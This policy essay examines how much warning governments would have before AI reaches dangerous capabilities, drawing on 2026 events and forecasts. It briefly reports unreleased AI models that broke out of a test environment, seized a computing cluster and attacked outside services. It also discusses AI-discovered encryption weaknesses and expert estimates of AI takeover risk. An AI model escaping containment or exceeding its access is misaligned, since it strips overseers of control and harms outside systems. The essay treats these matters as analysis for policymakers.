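A temporary measure can provide protection until rules are ready, as the recombinant-DNA case shows. In 1974 biologists had just learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared this might create dangerous microbes. Paul Berg and other leading researchers publicly asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, and scientists largely complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss safety precautions. The US National Institutes of Health issued its guidelines 16 months later, almost two years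 after the pause began.

It helped that the people who raised the alarm were doing the experiments themselves, and that most of them depended on public grants. The guidelines bound only researchers at institutions with federal funding. AI companies have private money and close competitors, so they have less reason to comply with a similar request.

### Shortening the response

Governments can do much of the slow work before a warning arrives. Suppose the legislature's ten months consist of two months to decide what to do, five to pass a law, and three to hire staff and set up an office. An emergency plan could eliminate the first step and a law passed in advance the second, while trained staff might cut the third to one month. Auditors who already work inside the company could halve the six-month detection delay. With a lead time of 12 months, the savings add up as follows:

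| Preparation | Detection delay (months) | Response time (months) | Usable warning (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| Powers granted in advance | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Also an emergency plan | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Also trained staff | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Also auditors inside the company | 3 | 1 | 8 |

The European Commission can now evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). It can use these powers on models that did not exist when legislators wrote the EU AI Act. But its evaluation unit has only 36 people to cover every major developer (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

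The UK's AI Security Institute has technical staff but cannot compel a company to give it access. A company that expects a bad result could refuse or delay, and officials would have to persuade it or ask Parliament for a new law.

Some rules could take effect automatically once a model crosses a threshold. That removes the debate about what to do, but it gives everyone who dislikes the consequences a reason to dispute whether the model crossed it. Anthropic's threshold for research acceleration led to almost four months of uncertainty, even though the company had written the rule itself. An automatic rule therefore needs an independent judge and a deadline, or the time saved in responding may be lost in deciding whether the threshold was crossed.

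The US government has relied mostly on agreements. In late September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves. By mid-October, a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force had started work with a 120-day deadline and told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Legislation would probably have taken longer, but companies can quickly abandon a voluntary accord.

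### Duties to forecast

An oversight body can also start before there is any signal if someone gives it a credible forecast. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter define tiers of risk and forecast when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities.

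Probabilities are more useful than a single date. Suppose a developer estimates a 10% chance of reaching the next tier within 8 months and a 50% chance within 14, and an official needs 10 months to put a response in place. Waiting for the 14-month date to come closer would be a mistake, because the chance that the model arrives before the response is already above 10%. Under the earlier rule for false alarms, with a threshold of 1 in 20, the official should have begun work some time ago.

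The developer still writes its own forecast, so it can postpone trouble by predicting a late date. Regulators could discourage this by keeping the forecasts and comparing them with what happened. Honest forecasters can also be wrong, as METR's staff were when they did not expect the acceleration they found at Anthropic. A duty to forecast therefore works best if developers must update their estimates whenever research speeds up.

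### The cryptography case of 2026

In late 2026, governments and companies had to respond to a danger that physical experiments could not delay: new weaknesses in encryption.

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes two attacks that researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

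More serious findings stayed private. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told two US agencies that progress on mathematics that could help break encryption was much faster than they had expected. The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. The companies had not broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Private talks had begun in the summer.

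The NSA then reportedly asked all three companies to pause their AI-powered cryptography research. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the companies had done so, in a story Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One source said Anthropic's research had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei also reports the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied. The NSA has pushed back on the reports, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

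On 2 December, US agencies announced publicly that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, though these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which relies on different mathematics. Two days before the agencies' announcement, Anthropic had announced a separate, theoretical attack on post-quantum standards. In the confusion that followed, even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, and cryptocurrency prices plunged, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

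In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the US government and that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun adding safeguards to stop the models from helping with new attacks, but the statement did not mention a pause. They also promised to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

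If the Reuters sources are right, a request from a trusted agency stopped research at three competing companies within a few months, without a new law. Replacing the encryption takes longer. Two wealthy companies that knew about the problem before nearly everyone else have scheduled the work to last until the end of June 2027, almost seven months after the NSA's announcement. Hospitals and small banks will probably need more time. It is already too late to protect some secrets, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them once a method exists.

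Outsiders cannot work out the detection delay because the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. Secrecy has a good justification here, since a published method could help attackers, but it also meant that other governments and everyone who had to replace their encryption lost months of preparation.

The NSA is now considering more permanent rules, according to the Reuters story. The rules might require government security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency the first look at important findings. An early look would shorten the agency's detection delay, but clearances could shut out many of the foreign cryptographers who would otherwise help find and repair weaknesses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign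 companies will do the research anyway.

The companies' account somewhat supports Soghoian's objection. If two of them separately found weaknesses within a few months, a third developer with a similar model could probably do so too. A pause would then gain time only until someone outside the agreement has such a model.

### The second clock

The first warning period lasts until one company has a dangerous capability. The second lasts from then until almost anyone can use it, and defenders can use that time to repair what the capability threatens.

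Estimates of this second period from 2026 vary. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. One of the Reuters sources cited estimates that put Chinese models 90 days behind American ones. The gap appears to be wider in hacking, where Epoch AI estimated 6 to 7 months in October and the AI Security Institute estimated 4 to 7.

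One reason for the difference is that Raschka used an overall score from many benchmarks. A developer that is catching up can concentrate on widely used tests and may still lag on long attacks in which one mistake ruins the attempt. The measured gap also depends on the date of the comparison. Suppose a new open-weight model matches a closed model that is three months old, and the next open-weight model arrives six months later. Just before it arrives, the gap is nine months. An analyst could therefore correctly report any gap from three to nine months.

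The hacking estimates are more relevant to an oversight body planning defences against hacking, though it would be prudent to prepare for the shorter gap. Suppose that a defence takes seven months, about as long as the two companies have given themselves to replace their encryption, and that a company uses a new model internally for two months before releasing it.

| Gap after release (months) | Margin if defenders learn at release (months) | Margin if they learn when the model first exists (months) |
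|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | −2 |
| 4 | −3 | −1 |
| 7 | 0 | 2 |

Early disclosure helps in every row, but it is enough only in the row with the longest gap. Companies seem to see the timing similarly. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks.

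A dangerous capability can spread more slowly than these figures imply if using it takes a lot of computing power, because few people could afford to run thousands of copies of an open-weight model on a hard mathematical problem. It can also spread much faster. A mathematical method for breaking a code fits in a short document, and an attacker who steals the document doesn't need the model that discovered the method.

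### Whether visible harm would bring action

An obvious disaster caused by AI, known in AI policy as a warning shot, leads to effective limits on AI development only if it meets a demanding set of conditions. Two of the most discussed examples could each fail several of these conditions, even though many people expect governments to act after such a disaster.

| Condition | Pandemic caused with AI's help | AI-enabled attack on infrastructure |
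|---|---|---|
| It happens | Plausible | Likely |
| It leaves time to act | Doubtful, since the crisis would absorb governments | Probably |
| People feel its effects | Yes | Yes, if essential services stop |
| It is sudden | Yes | Doubtful if attacks worsen gradually |
| It surprises people | Yes | Doubtful, after years of warnings |
| People blame AI | Doubtful | Probably |
| They turn against AI development | Doubtful, since AI would help find treatments | Doubtful, since defenders would want better AI |
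| A workable policy is ready | Depends on preparation | Depends on preparation |

COVID-19 killed many millions of people, yet scientists still dispute its origin and governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. Proving that AI helped someone make a pathogen could be even harder, particularly if the person used an open-weight model that left no records with a company. Military uses of AI might weaken restraint, because a government that sees a rival win battles with AI will probably want more of it.

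The list of conditions can make failure look more certain than it is. If an event has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the last seven conditions, it has only a 21% chance of meeting them all. But there may be several such events, and with five independent chances of 21%, at least one would succeed about 69% of the time. The real figure could be lower, because people get used to repeated incidents and later events leave less time to act.

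Preparation is the condition governments can most easily control. In July 1962, American newspapers reported the severe birth defects that the sedative thalidomide had caused abroad. Congress passed a stricter drug law less than three months later. It already had a text to work from, because Senator Estes Kefauver had been promoting a drug bill since the previous year.

AI incidents in 2026 have produced quick but mild responses. In July, several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The voluntary accord came about two months later and the task force soon after that, though other events may have contributed to both. The cryptography findings had harmed nobody when the NSA reportedly asked for a pause. Unlike most legislatures, the agency had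 the expertise to understand a technical warning, so it did not need a disaster to convince it.

### Preparing without slowing research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, examined their case. It found empirical support for rapid progress towards automating AI research, but thought the evidence on how much this would speed up AI, and how dangerous it would be, was much weaker. It concluded that the government should prepare now and decide later whether to slow development.

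IFP proposes a conditional form of pacing. Officials would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff from that research to other work, such as bringing existing AI to more users, making models safer, or strengthening society's defences. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

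Slowing research too early could delay new medicines and economic growth, but doing nothing could leave politicians to improvise after a crisis. IFP worries that they would then choose something crude, such as a broad ban on new data centres. It therefore recommends measures that would be useful even if the risks turned out to be small, and that wouldn't put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage. It also wants to avoid creating powers that a government is likely to misuse.

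Its 23 recommendations include at least $84 million a year for CAISI, legal protection for whistleblowers, and reporting on how far companies have automated their research. Others would fund technology for verifying how data centres use their chips. Countries would need this technology to trust one another to keep an international agreement. Developing it may take years, so there is a strong case for starting before anyone has agreed to a limit.

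People who want to halt the most advanced research immediately argue that preparation depends on a warning that may come too late or never come. IFP leaves the thresholds for later analysis, and it raises but does not answer the question of how long policymakers would have if progress remained exponential. A conditional rule loses much of its benefit if officials start negotiating its threshold only when a company is close to reaching it. Officials could reduce this problem by agreeing on a provisional threshold now and revising it as evidence arrives.

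Some of IFP's recommendations would also change how much time governments have to act, but in opposite directions. IFP wants tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against model theft, which would lengthen the time before foreign developers catch up. But it also wants the United States to build more data centres and power supply. If companies use the extra capacity for experiments, American research will speed up and reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

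## Estimates of the time that is left

In the autumn of 2026 forecasters published many new estimates of when AI will reach dangerous capabilities, often in response to METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimates range from early 2027 to the next century, partly because the forecasters are predicting different events.

### What the forecasts are about

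*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people may mean by "AI timelines", including a system gaining a particular ability, AI taking over AI research, and AI visibly taking over the world. Warning is useful only until another event on the list, the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. That point could come well before a visible takeover. Most forecasters instead date the arrival of capabilities, which are easier to define.

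The forecast date for a capability can depend on how the capability is defined. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, counts AI research as fully automated once the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%, a threshold Cotra calls arbitrary. A much easier milestone would be AI's first ability to make any progress at all without people. Cotra warns that, for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast of the time left, so two people who agree about everything else might answer "18 months" and "four years".

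### Forecasts of full automation in 2027

The most detailed case for an early date comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

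They used six methods:

| Method | Date of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research of each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
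| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of a software-driven explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the methods start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. An error in either would move several dates at once. Lifland and colleagues say the METR report influenced them more than any other source, and that they published quickly and may have made mistakes.

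The earliest date is also the hardest to trust. The group simulated many possible futures with the full model and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large. The remaining runs are a reasonable guide if the model was sound and something unlikely happened, but they may match November by accident if the model was wrong about how automation works. The group looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion. When it also required a factor of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the rise in most runs that reach 1.7.

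Projections from the automation data can depend heavily on the choice of curve. In figures that GovAI cites, the share of Anthropic's research work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August. A straight line through these points rises 5 percentage points a month and reaches 100% in November 2027. But a share like this often follows an S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle. A logistic curve through the same points passes 90% around the end of 2026 and 99% in April 2027. Even 100% on this measure would not be full automation in Cotra's sense, because people would still supervise the work and decide what to do next. Narayanan notes that the highest level on Anthropic's chart, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at zero.

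Cotra reached a similar date by a simpler method. If AI keeps speeding up researchers by larger and larger factors as it improves, what Cotra calls a "naive" extrapolation from November 2026 gives superintelligence within a year. Still, Cotra considers METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years.

GovAI's paper, often mentioned alongside these forecasts, gives no date of its own. It says that some experts think full automation could come within the next few years, but it is mostly about what would follow. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that in one scenario a year's worth of advances takes a matter of weeks. If that means four weeks, progress is 13 times faster, and a gap that would have taken 24 months to close takes less than two. GovAI's paper, whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist,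 calls an intelligence explosion far from certain because bottlenecks such as computing power could prevent it.

### Why others expect a longer wait

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings on how far AI is automating AI research, but later became uncomfortable with what people were inferring from them. Most people with long timelines doubt the later step from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything, because it may require data from outside the AI company. METR's report contains no evidence about that step, so Tadepalli sees no reason for the report to change their minds.

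Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic's progress sped up partly because the company had more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different quantity. This objection doesn't change the current pace, since dangerous capabilities would arrive just as soon whether the speedup came from chips or from AI systems doing research. But it weakens the case for expecting the pace to keep rising, because AI systems that are better at research might well improve their successors, while more chips don't design still more chips within a few months.

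Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, who expects full automation much later. The two disagreed less than Patel had expected. Erdil thinks there is about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Even so, Erdil predicts that 2027 will bring AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

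The most distant dates come from surveys. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, the median was 2116. Different wordings of the same question can change the answers by 10 to 15 years. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one from a survey the year before, so neither date is a good guide to what the same researchers would answer now.

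| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research | Median 2030 or 2031 |
| Greenblatt | AI that beats all humans on the job | Median about 2033 |
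| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | Median 2047 |

Patel's own date comes from *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). The date is striking because Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI's poor ability to learn on the job makes it less productive than its test scores suggest. Greenblatt gave his dates on the Dwarkesh Podcast before METR published its report, and may have changed them since.

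### Forecasts of danger

The estimates in the table are not probabilities of harm. A superhuman AI researcher could work safely under supervision, and a much weaker system could help someone attack a power grid. Companies found weaknesses in encryption in 2026, before anyone had fully automated AI research, so danger could come before full automation.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is unusual in giving separate estimates for capability and danger. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, at about one in three within a year if nobody slows down. He put the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity in that year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

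The one-in-three estimate assumes that development continues at its present speed, while the 10% estimate allows for companies taking precautions that slow them down. Christiano thinks the risk is significantly above 10% if they don't take those precautions. If only a superintelligence could take over, his figures imply that, at full speed, the chance of a takeover once superintelligence exists is well above 30% (10% divided by one third). This fits with the summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which gives even odds of a disastrous outcome if developers go as fast as they can.

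These judgements come from experience, and nobody can check them against a record of past takeovers. But Christiano argues that the response would go badly because companies' security is too weak to stop thieves from taking a superintelligence or the methods for building it. A company that paused to make its system safe might therefore lose it to someone less careful. He also doubts that current risk assessment would catch the problem in time.

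METR's low estimate of the risk from Anthropic's July models is compatible with Christiano's warning, because METR assessed models that already existed and Christiano was talking about models that companies might build over the following year.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Over the past 18 months, most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, since what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

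Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

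Predictions about the economy have held up better. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. Forecasts of a late date therefore deserve more doubt for hacking or code-breaking, where a computer can check the result, than for dangers that depend on businesses adopting AI.

Good forecasters have also underestimated the pace of progress. Cotra came third out of more than 400 people in a survey of forecasts for 2025, according to Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*. On 14 January 2026, the best measured model could complete five-hour software tasks about half the time. Cotra's median guess was that the best model would do the same for 24-hour tasks by the end of the year, with a range of roughly 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.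 Cotra then raised the guess to more than 100 hours in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a post on Cotra's own blog, Planned Obsolescence. No model had yet been measured at 24 hours, but Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after another ten months.

Ryan Greenblatt had reasons for caution that looked sound at the time. In August 2025, he noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) that the large jump some people had expected that year hadn't come. Progress on software tasks was perhaps 50% faster than its long-run average. That autumn, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave his forecast that AI would speed up research engineering about twofold by early 2027. He put the chance of Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by then at 6%.

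To make Anthropic's prediction testable, Greenblatt worked out the intermediate steps it would require. Engineers would need to work about 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, almost 3 times in June and 5 times in September. Kwa's spring estimate of about 2.5 times for research staff as a whole is close to this schedule, while Cotra's estimate of 10 times in November is far ahead of it. Greenblatt had expected AI to add 15% to 30% to the overall pace of progress in 2026, but METR's figures imply about 70%. His 6% forecast is still open because he gave Anthropic until July 2027.

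The AI Futures Project's forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Its 2025 scenario was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. The group then shortened its forecasts, and Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident, but one report overturned their expectations less than three months later.

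Christiano's views have changed even more. In 2023, the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Paul Christiano* described his timelines as modest, with 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He may have had a different milestone in mind then, but he now gives about twice the earlier probability to a single year.

Todd's experience suggests that forecasters should not automatically move their dates earlier. He had been averaging an old, slower trend with a newer, faster one, and his forecasts became more accurate after he stopped doing this at the end of 2025. Someone who has already made that correction would overshoot by making it again. Mowshowitz worries that some people are now doing so by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

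### Usable warning when the pace keeps rising

A date for an AI milestone becomes usable warning only after subtracting the delays in noticing and acting. The inputs in the following calculation are illustrative. A dangerous capability lies 24 months away at the old pace. The acceleration factor is 2 today and doubles every six months, so after t months it is 2 × 2^(t/6). Adding up the progress from now until month T, by integrating, gives

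(12/ln 2) × (2^(T/6) − 1) = 24

which means that 2^(T/6) = 1 + 2 ln 2, or about 2.39, and T is about 7.5 months.

This example assumes an oversight body that is faster than the legislature in the earlier examples. It takes three months to notice and believe the signal, slightly less time than the public waited for METR's assessment of Anthropic's July models. It then takes six months to act, which is realistic only for an agency that already has the powers it needs. Its usable warning is 7.5 − 3 − 6 = −1.5 months.

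A rising pace can also mislead an official who knows exactly how far away the danger is. Three months in, when the official becomes convinced, research has covered about 7 of the 24 months of progress and the factor has risen to 2.8. Because the pace keeps rising, the remaining 17 months of progress will take only four and a half calendar months. An official who assumed the factor would stay at 2.8 would expect six months, exactly as long as the response takes.

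If the danger also requires 12 months of physical work after the AI is ready, and AI can only halve that time, the lead time grows to 13.5 months and the usable warning to 4.5 months.

### Which input matters most

With a gap of G months, a starting factor a and a doubling time of d months, the general formula is

T = d × log₂(1 + G ln 2/(ad))

The table shows how halving or doubling each input separately affects usable warning. With all inputs unchanged, usable warning is −1.5 months on the software route and 4.5 months on the physical route.

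| Input and starting value | Software route, halved | Software route, doubled | Physical route, halved | Physical route, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at the old pace (24 months) | −4.4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 8.5 |
| Acceleration factor now (2) | 2.5 | −4.4 | 8.5 | 1.6 |
| Time for the factor to double (6 months) | −3.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| Detection delay (3 months) | 0.0 | −4.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Response time (6 months) | 1.5 | −7.5 | 7.5 | −1.5 |
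| Physical work without AI (12 months) | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 10.5 |

On the software route, response time makes the largest difference, as the estimate changes by nine months between halving and doubling it. The gap and the current factor come next, with equal and opposite effects because only their ratio enters the formula. The doubling time matters least because the capability arrives after little more than one doubling, which leaves little time for compounding.

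Over realistic ranges, usable warning varies more with a government's preparation than with the uncertainty about how fast AI research is going. If the current factor takes the lowest and highest values METR found across its analyses, 1.1 and 2.9, usable warning is 1.9 and −3.2 months respectively, a difference of about five months. If the response takes one month, as it might with powers, plans and staff in place, usable warning is 3.5 months. If it takes 23 months, as new American laws have, usable warning is −18.5 months, which is 22 months less.

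The gap is the input that nobody has measured, and forecasters disagree about it by years. If the speed-up factor keeps doubling, a gap of two years at the old pace closes in 7.5 months and a gap of ten years closes in 18, so eight years of disagreement shrink to about ten months. If the factor stops at 4, perhaps because experiments run short of chips, the two-year gap still closes in 7.7 months, but the ten-year gap takes 32. Whether computing power limits an intelligence explosion therefore makes a large difference to the time left only if the danger is far away.

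### The two routes compared

The physical route gives six months more warning in most rows of the table, but this depends partly on the assumption that nobody starts the physical stage until the AI is ready. A team that has already built its laboratory and finished half of the experiments would need only three more months, which cuts usable warning from 4.5 months to 1.5.

The other assumption is that AI can at most halve the time the physical work takes. Usable warning would again be 1.5 months if AI cut that time to a quarter, and 10.5 months if AI couldn't shorten it at all.

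Physical work also limits how late the oversight body can be. If a sudden breakthrough closed the whole gap at once, the body would be nine months late on the software route but three months late on the physical route, because the experiments would still take six months. If AI couldn't shorten the experiments, the body would have three months to spare even after such a breakthrough. An agency that needs 23 months to respond would be too late on both routes in every case in the table, except in the row that changes its response time.

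### Why a single date misleads

Forecasters usually summarise a wide range of possibilities with a single year, and different summaries of the same forecast can be years apart. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose the year in the title of *AI 2027* because they thought it the single most likely one. Their median dates were later because they also gave some probability to much slower progress. A reader who took 2027 as the median would overestimate their confidence in that year.

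Medians cause another problem when someone subtracts one from another. Greenblatt's medians for full research automation and for AI that beats all humans on the job are two or three years apart. It looks as though governments would have that long between the two. But Greenblatt expects the second milestone within about a year of the first, and says that the difference between the medians is larger than the typical wait. Five equally likely scenarios, invented for illustration, show how this can happen:

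| Scenario | Full research automation | AI beats all humans on the job | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2029 | 1 |
| B | 2030 | 2031 | 1 |
| C | 2031 | 2036 | 5 |
| D | 2032 | 2033 | 1 |
| E | 2040 | 2041 | 1 |

The median dates, 2031 and 2033, are two years apart, but in four of the five scenarios the gap is one year. A government that relied on the medians would probably have half the time it expected.

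An average hides even more. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the lead time is 7.5 months, a 30% chance that it is 24 months and a 50% chance that it is ten years. The average is nearly six years. With a detection delay of three months, the results for three different response times are:

| Response time (months) | Average usable warning (months) | Chance of acting too late |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 43 | 50% |
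| 6 | 60 | 20% |
| 1 | 65 | 0% |

Even the slowest government has more than three and a half years to spare on average, but it also has an even chance of being too late. Faster procedures seem to add little when judged by the average, but spare years if dangerous capabilities arrive late can't make up for a missed deadline if they arrive early.

Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to treat forecasts as defence planners treat a possible war, preparing for it without first agreeing on how likely it is. Mowshowitz adds that a plan must still work if the crucial events come later than 2027. For example, a pause that companies could sustain for only six months would be of little use if they began it two years too soon.
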